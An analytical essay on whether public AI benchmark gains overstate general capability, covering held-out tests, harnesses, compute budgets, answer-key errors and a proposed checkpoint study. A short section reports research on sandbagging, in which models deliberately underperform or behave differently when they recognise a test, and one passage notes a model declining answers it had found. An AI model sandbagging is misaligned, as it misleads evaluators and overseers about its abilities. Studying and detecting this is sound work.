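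GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the foundation's unpublished semi-private set. This is some evidence of an advantage on the public games, though they may just be easier. Either way, a gap of less than six points can't account for a rise to 62.7% on unpublished games.

Existing models may already have had part of the ability that these games test. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues gave existing models a harness that has them write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without further training. The foundation has not verified this result, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score. Chollet objects to harnesses built specifically for the benchmark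 but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness built around these games supplies part of the method that a model is supposed to find for itself.

The best evidence against narrow preparation is that Astra did well on both unfamiliar tests. Practice on colour-grid puzzles should help little with a wilderness card game. Epoch AI published EBR-bench only nine weeks before Astra's release, which left little time to build training around it. OpenAI may have trained Astra on a wide range of games, but Astra would still have had to apply what it learned to games it had not seen.

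Robot control, at which Claude Fable 5.2 improved so sharply, provides a contrasting case. The scores that Hindustan Times reports suggest something more specific than a general advance:

| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | RoboDojo (robot control) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 64.9% |

Astra led Fable 5.1 by 9.2 points in coding but only 2.2 in robot control. Fable 5.2 then beat Astra by 4.4 points in coding and 35.1 in robot control. If one general ability determined both scores, a small lead in coding would be unlikely to go with such a large lead in robot control. Better vision or training on related robot tasks would explain the difference more easily.

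EBR-bench and ARC-AGI-3 are both closed games with fixed rules and automatic scoring. Progress on them is therefore good evidence that abilities transfer to new verifiable tasks, but much weaker evidence about other work. ARC Prize says that it does not claim Astra is artificial general intelligence, and that ARC-AGI-3 does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### Public and held-out scores compared

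A held-out test of ordinary work avoids some of these problems. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built one called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. Its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July give scores on both PortBench and the public SWE-bench Verified:

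| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 73% | 41% |

The two tests rank the seven models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That is higher than the 0.79 Epoch AI found for public benchmarks in the same category, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. In this case, a public score is therefore a good guide to which model is better.

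A public benchmark score is a poor guide to how much better one model is than another. Opus 4.6 beats DeepSeek V4 by about 5 points on the public test and 16 on the held-out one. GPT-5.5 is 6 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points ahead on PortBench.

The gap between the two scores is large for both Chinese developers, at 34 points for GLM-5.2 and 30 for DeepSeek V4, but it is also 32 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, has a gap of only 3 points, and Anthropic's three models range from 10 to 26. These results do not establish that the Chinese developers trained more heavily for public benchmarks. Weaker models may fall further simply because PortBench is harder. The tests also involve different kinds of programming, so a model could be better at one without having practised for either.

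The gains between Anthropic's models are more directly relevant. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the public score rose by 8 points and the held-out score by less than 1. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the public score rose by about 11 points and the held-out score by 20. If a point on each test is worth the same, the public test overstated the first improvement and understated the second. Opus 4.8's PortBench score has a standard error of 4 points, so the model may have made a real gain that PortBench missed.

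A developer's choice of benchmarks can also make a model look better than it is. In DeepSeek's reported results, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The gap also appeared on a public set of cybersecurity challenges that DeepSeek had not reported, where V4 scored an estimated 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The two models were nearly level on several older science and mathematics tests, but both scored above 90% on these, which left little room for a difference.

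Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, though it agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding at release. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance for its DeepSeek evaluation, and in both evaluations it reproduced some of the developer's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

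### Why new tests start with low scores

New tests are a biased sample of unfamiliar tasks, because test makers look for tasks that models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the ARC benchmarks as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Epoch AI wanted games at which AI systems "start out weak". If models had played Earthborne Rangers well from the start, Epoch AI would probably have chosen another game. A low first score therefore shows that current models fail some unfamiliar tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

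Choosing tasks that current models fail can also exaggerate later gains. Suppose two models can each play five of ten games, and chance decides which five. A tester publishes only the five games that the older model fails. The older model scores 0% on this test and the newer one scores 50% on average, although neither is better overall. Real models share many strengths and weaknesses, which makes the effect smaller. On ARC-AGI-3, models from four companies all scored below 1% at launch, so the particular weaknesses of one model cannot explain the low initial scores.

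The same selection shapes the history of the series, because each time models caught up, the foundation made a new test that they failed. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Someone who looks only at the latest version will always see models failing at first, however much they have improved on earlier versions.

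Once a test is published, developers can train for it, which causes the opposite problem. Selection lowers first scores the most, while later scores may benefit from months of practice on similar tasks. Both effects make the rise look larger, so the climb from 0.50% to 62.7% probably overstates how much models improved at unfamiliar tasks in general. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends that test makers make their private tasks different in kind from the public examples, so that practice on imitations helps less. Even then, developers can learn something about where their models are weak from each result on the private tasks.

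## How benchmarks can understate what a model can do

A score can also understate what a model can do, because it records the result with one prompt, one harness and one computing budget, and the same model may do much better under other conditions. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget or some extra training to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI models, checks for eight such choices, including the reasoning mode, the effort setting, the tools and the prompting strategy. The audit cannot detect whether a paper that reports its prompting strategy used a poor prompt.

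### Three meanings of ability

Default performance is how well a model does with ordinary settings and a single attempt. Testers can measure it by running the model as most users do. Published scores may not show even this, because the prompt, harness and computing budget in a test often differ from those in real products, as Ho and colleagues note.

Elicited performance is the best a model does when testers may change anything except the model. To measure it, they can try several set-ups on practice tasks, then run the best one on new tasks, since it may have done best in practice by chance. The result is a lower bound because testers can't rule out a better set-up.

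Testers can also train the model on a few examples and then test it on other tasks. A large jump after very little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Chen and colleagues' medical questions are probably an example, since a tenth of the training questions produced 90% of the gain. With more examples, it becomes harder to tell whether the training brought out an ability or taught it, and there is no natural line between the two.

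"Underlying ability" usually means elicited performance or performance after light training. A firm choosing a chatbot for its staff may care only about default performance. Someone judging whether a well-funded attacker could misuse a model needs to know its elicited performance, and also its performance after further training if anyone can download the model. Testers can use any of these three measures to show progress from one model to the next, provided they use the same one for both models.

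### Harnesses and computing budgets

Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. By comparison, the rise in the best score that OpenAI examined in its audit was 6 points over six months. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by far more.

Epoch AI finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, and 80.4% with a different harness. This small gap fits Epoch AI's finding, but it is weak support because it comes from one strong model on a different benchmark.

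A tester who keeps adjusting the harness to suit one model may end up fitting it to the benchmark's own tasks, so the higher of two scores isn't always the better estimate of what the model can do. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out how much the best models can do.

Harnesses can also break without anyone noticing, so that a software fault looks like the model's mistake. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, drawing on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks. One benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it was not sure that the information was enough. A higher reasoning setting also lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

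Computing budgets have a clearer effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt instead of a typical 64,000. On FrontierMath, they allowed 10 million instead of 1 million. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary. Models could also revise an answer after submitting it.

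Larger budgets substantially raised scores on both of these benchmarks, as well as on a test of command-line work and on cybersecurity tasks. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, chose simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound.

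Some of the extra score may come from help that users seldom have. In one version of the experiment, models learned whether each answer was right and could keep trying, up to 999 times. A programmer with good tests can give a model similar feedback, which a lawyer who wants advice has no way to do. McFadyen and colleagues also ran the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity without this feedback, and found that it mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. Their FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its scores are imprecise.

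### Faulty service

Many testers use a model through a company that hosts it, and the same model can score very differently depending on the provider. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond, the hard science test, through different providers. On its chart, GLM-4.6 scores about 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers returned empty answers, cut answers short or rejected requests that arrived too quickly. One provider never received the correct reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model performed the same at all three levels.

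This range shows how bad the service can be, but it doesn't measure the usual error in published scores. In the experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, which it does not normally do for the results it publishes.

Developers report smaller but still large effects from the interface through which software sends requests to a model. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one, though the company has a reason to promote its interface.

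Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says new releases often come with bugs that providers fix over time. Independent scores from the first days after a release are therefore the most likely to be too low, and a later rise may only mean the service has improved.

### Errors in the test

FrontierMath had far more faulty problems than the 7% Epoch AI originally estimated. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers checked the flags before the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

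Scores on the corrected FrontierMath benchmark rose "across the board", but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4.

Such errors can make a model's gains look smaller than they are. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If the original version marked every right answer to those 19 as wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62%. A model that improved from solving 40% of the problems to 80% would have appeared to gain about 25 percentage points instead of 40.

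The same calculation suggests that the correction explains little of the rise on Tier 4 from about 5% in July 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 98%. If the faulty problems were as hard as the rest, the 5% would have been about 8% without the errors. The errors lowered strong models' scores much more, because those models gave many more correct answers that could be marked wrong.

Errors in the answer key may also have distorted forecasts. Before the correction, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. The errors may explain part of that apparent limit.

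Other benchmarks have similar faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated auditor that finds incomplete task descriptions and unstated software requirements. Stanford HAI describes formatting errors that cause a test to mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI found over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified that likewise reject correct code.

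### Ceilings and missing skills

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so any successor can gain at most 2 points, however much better it is at mathematics. A study cited in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of this problem on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

The same paper tests whether how models solve easy problems can reveal differences that their scores no longer show. The researchers took the questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They had a language model compare newer and older models' correct solutions to those questions, and used the comparisons to predict each newer model's ability on harder questions. The squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that assigned every newer model the older models' average ability. This baseline is easy to beat because newer models are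 usually better than that average.

In mathematics and science, however, the method did no better than the baseline in four of ten half-year periods. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The solutions do contain information that is missing from the scores, but the method can fail when a new kind of model appears, which is when testers need it most.

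A benchmark can also miss an ability entirely, as SWE-bench Verified's tests missed the better code quality that METR's reviewers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns an answer, so it gets no credit for an original proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved, but that count includes solutions by people as well as by AI.

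### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do worse on purpose, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies the first possibility in models that researchers have instructed or trained to underperform. It describes further training on a few correct examples as a strong way to recover the hidden ability. Such experiments show that a low score can conceal ability, but not how much this affects the scores of released models. The concern is greater for tests of dangerous abilities than for public benchmarks, where developers want high scores. Recognising a test could also raise a model's score, if it makes the model try harder.

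### Scores that are too high and too low at once

Benchmark gains could still overstate general capability, because a score can understate how well a model does one kind of task while overstating how well it does the full range of tasks.

Suppose a coding benchmark run with a poor harness rises from 40% to 60% between two models. With a good harness, the older model would score 45% and the newer one 75%, so the real gain in coding is 30 points. Suppose also that verifiable tasks make up 30% of all tasks and each gain 30 points, while the other tasks gain an eighth as much, or 3.75 points. The average gain across all tasks is then 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 3.75 = 11.6 points. The published gain of 20 points therefore understates the gain in coding by 10 points and overstates the average gain across all tasks by about 8.

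Poor elicitation may also lower scores on the other tasks. If better instructions showed that the newer model had gained 15 points on those tasks instead of 3.75, the full gain would be 19.5 points and the published figure would be almost right. Anyone who finds weak transfer therefore needs to check whether poor elicitation lowered the model's scores on the tasks where it seemed not to improve.

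### Better elicitation that looks like a better model

When a company releases a new model with a new harness, a comparison with the old score mixes the effects of the two. Here are invented scores for two models, each run with two harnesses:

| | Plain harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 60% |
| Newer model | 55% | 62% |

If the company tested the older model with the plain harness and the newer one with the better harness, it would announce a gain of 12 points. With the same harness for both, the gain is 5 points or 2, depending on which harness is used. Anyone could therefore have got most of the published gain by running the older model with the better harness. Conversely, a tester who used the better harness only for the older model would see the score fall from 60% to 55% and conclude that the newer model was worse.

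In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, retested models performed significantly better, although the models themselves had not changed. Epoch AI's graph now shows only results from the new version by default. If Epoch AI had used the new set-up only for later models, the graph would have mixed improvements in the set-up with improvements in the models.

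Newer models may be better at using large computation budgets, and a test that gives an older and a newer model the same harness and the same small budget would miss that improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range, which shows both how well each model does with little computation and how much it gains from more.

The same confusion can arise with a single impressive result. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a geometry conjecture Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that this shows a gain in ability only if earlier models could not have done it, and reports that a mathematician got the already available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. If so, the older model may have had the ability before anyone elicited it. But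 anyone who repeats the work after the announcement knows that the conjecture is false, which is a large hint. A fair comparison would give the older model the same instructions and budget as the newer one, without revealing that the conjecture is false.

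## How to test whether benchmark gains overstate general capability

When a new model scores higher than the last one on public benchmarks, the gains may be broad, meaning that the model improved about as much at other kinds of work. They may be real but narrow, if it improved mainly at the kinds of task its developer trained it on. Or they may be partly false, because of leaked questions, a weak verifier or a larger computing budget. These explanations can combine, so a 20-point rise could consist of 5 false points and 15 real but narrow ones.

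| Observation | If gains are broad | If gains are real but narrow | If gains are partly false | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of the same kind | Full gain | Full gain | Smaller gain | False from real |
| Untrained kinds of task | Similar gain | Little gain | Smaller gain | Broad from narrow or false |
| Expert-judged work | Similar gain | Little gain | Smaller gain | Broad from narrow or false |
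| Same harness and budget for both models | Full gain | Full gain | Smaller gain, if budgets had differed | False from real |
| Higher public score | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Nothing** |
| Same models lead on most public benchmarks | Likely | Possible | Possible | **Nothing** |
| Experts reject much of the new model's work | Possible | Possible | Possible | **Nothing** |

Developers cannot tell whether a gain is narrow by testing a model only on the kind of task it was trained on. All of Shibaev and colleagues' Django training runs would have looked like successes to a developer who did not test other kinds of task.

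Fresh questions also need a stricter checker than the one used in training, because a shortcut like the one in Helff and colleagues' puzzles would otherwise work just as well on them.

### The decisive comparison

The most direct test would compare two checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model from just before and just after the developer trained it against verifiers. Both would have the same size and pre-training, so neither factor could explain a difference between them. The existing transfer experiments also compare models before and after training, but most used small models and tests with answer keys.

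The earlier checkpoint should already follow instructions well, because otherwise much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. If the developer mixed verifier training with other training, testers could measure what the verifiers added by comparing the final model with a third copy that received only the other training.

Before testing, the researchers would publish the task categories, the weight of each category and the results that would count for or against each explanation. Otherwise they could pick the categories that suit them after seeing the scores. The categories should include tasks the developer trained on, checkable tasks it did not train on, and work that has no verifier, such as advising a client.

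Sorting tasks this way requires access to the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) shows how a developer can do part of the sorting. It compared the full text of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This kind of check finds copies and paraphrases, but people would still have to decide whether, say, booking a flight and booking a hotel are the same kind of task.

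Both checkpoints would then attempt the same new tasks with the same prompts, harness, token limit and number of tries. Running the tasks at both a small and a large budget would show whether training mainly taught the model to use long answers. Experts would grade the work that has no verifier without knowing which checkpoint produced it. They would also grade some human work mixed in with the models' work, to show how strict they are.

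Suppose the later checkpoint gains 20 points on a public benchmark, 18 on fresh questions of the same kind, 8 on untrained checkable tasks and 4 on expert-judged work. If the three new categories are weighted at 30%, 30% and 40%, the full gain is 5.4 + 2.4 + 1.6 = 9.4 points, so the benchmark overstates it by 10.6 points. Of these, 2 come from features specific to the public questions, such as leaks, and 8.6 come from the benchmark's narrow range of tasks. This calculation uses the earlier overstatement formula, but with measured gains instead of an assumed transfer ratio.

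A point may still be easier to gain in one category than in another. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing tasks so that a third model gets about 40% right in each category. They should not choose tasks that the earlier checkpoint failed, because that would exaggerate the later checkpoint's gain.

### How many tasks the study needs

Suppose the earlier checkpoint gets 40% of a category right and the later one 45%. If each attempts its own random sample, the number of tasks per checkpoint is about

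n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55] / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points. The term in square brackets is the sum of the variances of a right-or-wrong result at the two success rates. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

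Giving both checkpoints the same tasks usually reduces this number, because many tasks are too easy or too hard for both. Only tasks on which their results differ provide information about the gain. Suppose the later checkpoint alone succeeds on 10% of the tasks and the earlier one alone on 5%. The bracket becomes 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and n falls to about 460. If the two checkpoints' results were unrelated, they would differ on 49% of tasks and n would be 1,530 again.

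The study also has to compare gains with each other. Suppose the trained category gains 20 points, with 24% of tasks solved only by the later checkpoint and 4% only by the earlier one, while an untrained category gains 5 points as above. Detecting the 15-point difference takes about 135 tasks in each category. The study therefore needs fewer tasks to show that a large gain is mostly narrow than to distinguish weak transfer from none, which requires detecting the 5-point gain itself.

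These figures assume separate tasks, and repeated tries at a few tasks are a poor substitute. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training, used eight task templates and rated 40 outputs for each version of its model, but warns that these are not 40 independent tasks. With five outputs per template and a correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same template, they would count as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent tasks.

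### Who could run it

For a leading commercial model, only the developer holds the earlier checkpoint and the training data. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders cannot measure how far the training data overlaps with tests, and they urge developers to report it. A developer could run the whole study alone, but it would have an obvious interest in the result.

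A better arrangement would be for the developer to host both checkpoints under neutral names while outside evaluators choose the tasks and hire the graders. The evaluators wouldn't need the model's weights, but they would have to trust the developer's account of the training data. They could also use each task only once, since the developer could record it.

METR and CAISI are natural candidates to run the study because they already test companies' models. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentioned both in a September 2026 discussion of who should get access inside the laboratories. Academics can run the study without permission on open models or on models they train themselves, but the results may not hold for much larger models.

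### Predicting success from a task's demands

Two existing methods can do part of this testing. The first, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), describes what each task requires and uses that to predict where a model will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) defines 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with examples for every level. The researchers had GPT-4o use the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and ran 15 models on the same questions.

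A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding many harder questions would lower its average score but should leave this figure about the same. The figure depends only on the model's own results, whereas its place on Epoch's index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

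Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model to predict its results. The program uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the model's chance of success. They judged these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

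| Questions to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. The ratings therefore capture something that carries over between tasks.

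On unfamiliar benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The larger drop for reasoning models is a problem here because training against verifiers shaped them most, either directly or through imitation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the declines to limited data, since the 20 benchmarks cover few of the possible combinations of demands and contain few questions hard enough for the best models.

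The first version of ADeLe also handles only text, and few of its questions require strong writing skills or social understanding. Its accuracy figures come from automatic grading, so they don't extend to work that needs an expert judge. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it built this version in early 2025.

ADeLe could still make the checkpoint study more informative. If training against verifiers brought narrow gains, the later checkpoint should improve on the reasoning scales and little elsewhere. Existing profiles give mixed evidence on whether the gains are narrow. Reasoning models did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and at social understanding. Their knowledge depended mostly on model size. These profiles compare different models, though, and the battery has only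 about 300 questions on social understanding.

The ratings can also help with choosing categories. A Chinese civil service exam in the collection is supposed to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a gain on it could come from any of them.

### Equal preparation before testing

The second method is to train every model on the same relevant data before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this because, they argued, one family of models may look better than another only because it had more practice on the kind of task in the test. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam without shared preparation, where some students happen to have already covered the material.

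Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models before and after extra training. For each model and benchmark, they trained a copy of the model on the benchmark's practice questions and tested it on separate ones. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before the extra training and 88% after it.

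The first principal component's share of the variance also rose, from 70% to 86%. So unequal preparation explains some of the disagreement between ordinary benchmark scores, which supports premise 2. The scores also share a strong common factor, which rises with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Among models without instruction training, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before the extra practice tended to rank higher after it (0.78), so the practice did not create the common ranking.

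This is good evidence that pre-training produces broad differences between models, but much weaker evidence about later training against verifiers. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and came out before 2025, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Agreement on rank also doesn't show how large the gains are, since two benchmarks can put models in the same order while scores rise by 20 points on one and 2 on the other.

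Wang and Heckel (2026) came closer to the checkpoint comparison in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They compared base models made for mathematics with versions that other researchers had trained further. They gave every model the same extra training, first on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Before this training, the further-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished, except for a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek's R1.

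Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task, and that underlying reasoning ability hardly differs. But the 27-point lead is based on scores from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves, so different test conditions may account for part of the change. The preparation was also reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it gave the base model some of the training whose effect was in question. The result does show that the base model needed little practice to catch up. A checkpoint study should report scores both with and without equal preparation, because people who use a model without further training still benefit from its familiarity with the task.

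Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend effort on raising their scores. It proves that the game has no stable outcome with ordinary benchmarks, since some developer can always do better by changing its choice. With equal preparation, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks models by their underlying quality. Real developers may not behave as the game assumes. Equal preparation also requires companies to let outsiders fine-tune their models, which some make difficult. It requires practice questions too, which many newer benchmarks lack.

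Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they are broken but fixable. His work with Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo suggests that absolute scores often change when the test data change slightly, but that model rankings on older benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, carried over surprisingly well to other tests. For language models, rankings carry over well only after the models are given equal preparation. On this view, benchmarks can show which model is better, but a 20-point rise is weak evidence of how much better it is.

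### Noisy grading

Experts often disagree about work that has no answer key. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in real workplaces may disagree about whether a task was done well, and METR's maintainers often rejected patches that their projects had already accepted.

Like errors in automatic checks, this noise makes gains look smaller. If graders accept 20% of the bad work and reject 20% of the good, a true gain of 10 points shows up as 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 6 points. The model would appear to improve less on expert-judged work than on checkable work even if it had improved equally on both, so noisy grading can be mistaken for weak transfer. Detecting the smaller gain would also take at least 2.8 times as many tasks.

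If three graders made their mistakes independently, taking their majority view would lower each error rate from 20% to about 10% and raise the measured gain to about 8 points. But fluent, empty writing might fool all three. Researchers could include work of known quality to measure how often that happens, then correct the gain. Clear criteria also help. Five people using ADeLe's written scales rated the demands of questions with an average agreement of 0.83, where 0.7 counts as good, although rating a question is probably easier than judging a report.

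All this takes time but isn't prohibitive. If three experts each spend half an hour grading each answer, and there are two answers to each of 460 tasks, one category takes 1,380 hours of expert work.

### The choice of categories

No list of categories or set of weights is neutral. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture* defines evaluation as measuring the difference between what people have said they expect of a system and how it performs. By that definition, someone always has to say what they expect first. Publishing the list in advance makes that choice visible but doesn't make it neutral.

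If every category gains less than the benchmark, the benchmark overstates the full gain whatever the weights are, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values. The weights affect only the size of the overstatement. In the example above, different weights could put the full gain anywhere from 4 to 18 points, which is still below the benchmark's 20. A category missing from the list could still have gained more than the benchmark, so the list should be long and varied.

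Publishing each category's gain separately, like the errors in Wu and colleagues' risk profile, avoids a problem with overall rankings. In earlier work, Zhang and Hardt compared multi-task benchmarks to voting systems and described how a minor change to the set of tasks can change the overall order when the tasks rank models very differently.

The ADeLe Team found that the initial list of categories matters little as long as researchers test how well each category predicts results on new tasks and keep the ones that predict well. This testing can show whether "legal reasoning" is a useful category, but not how much weight it should get.
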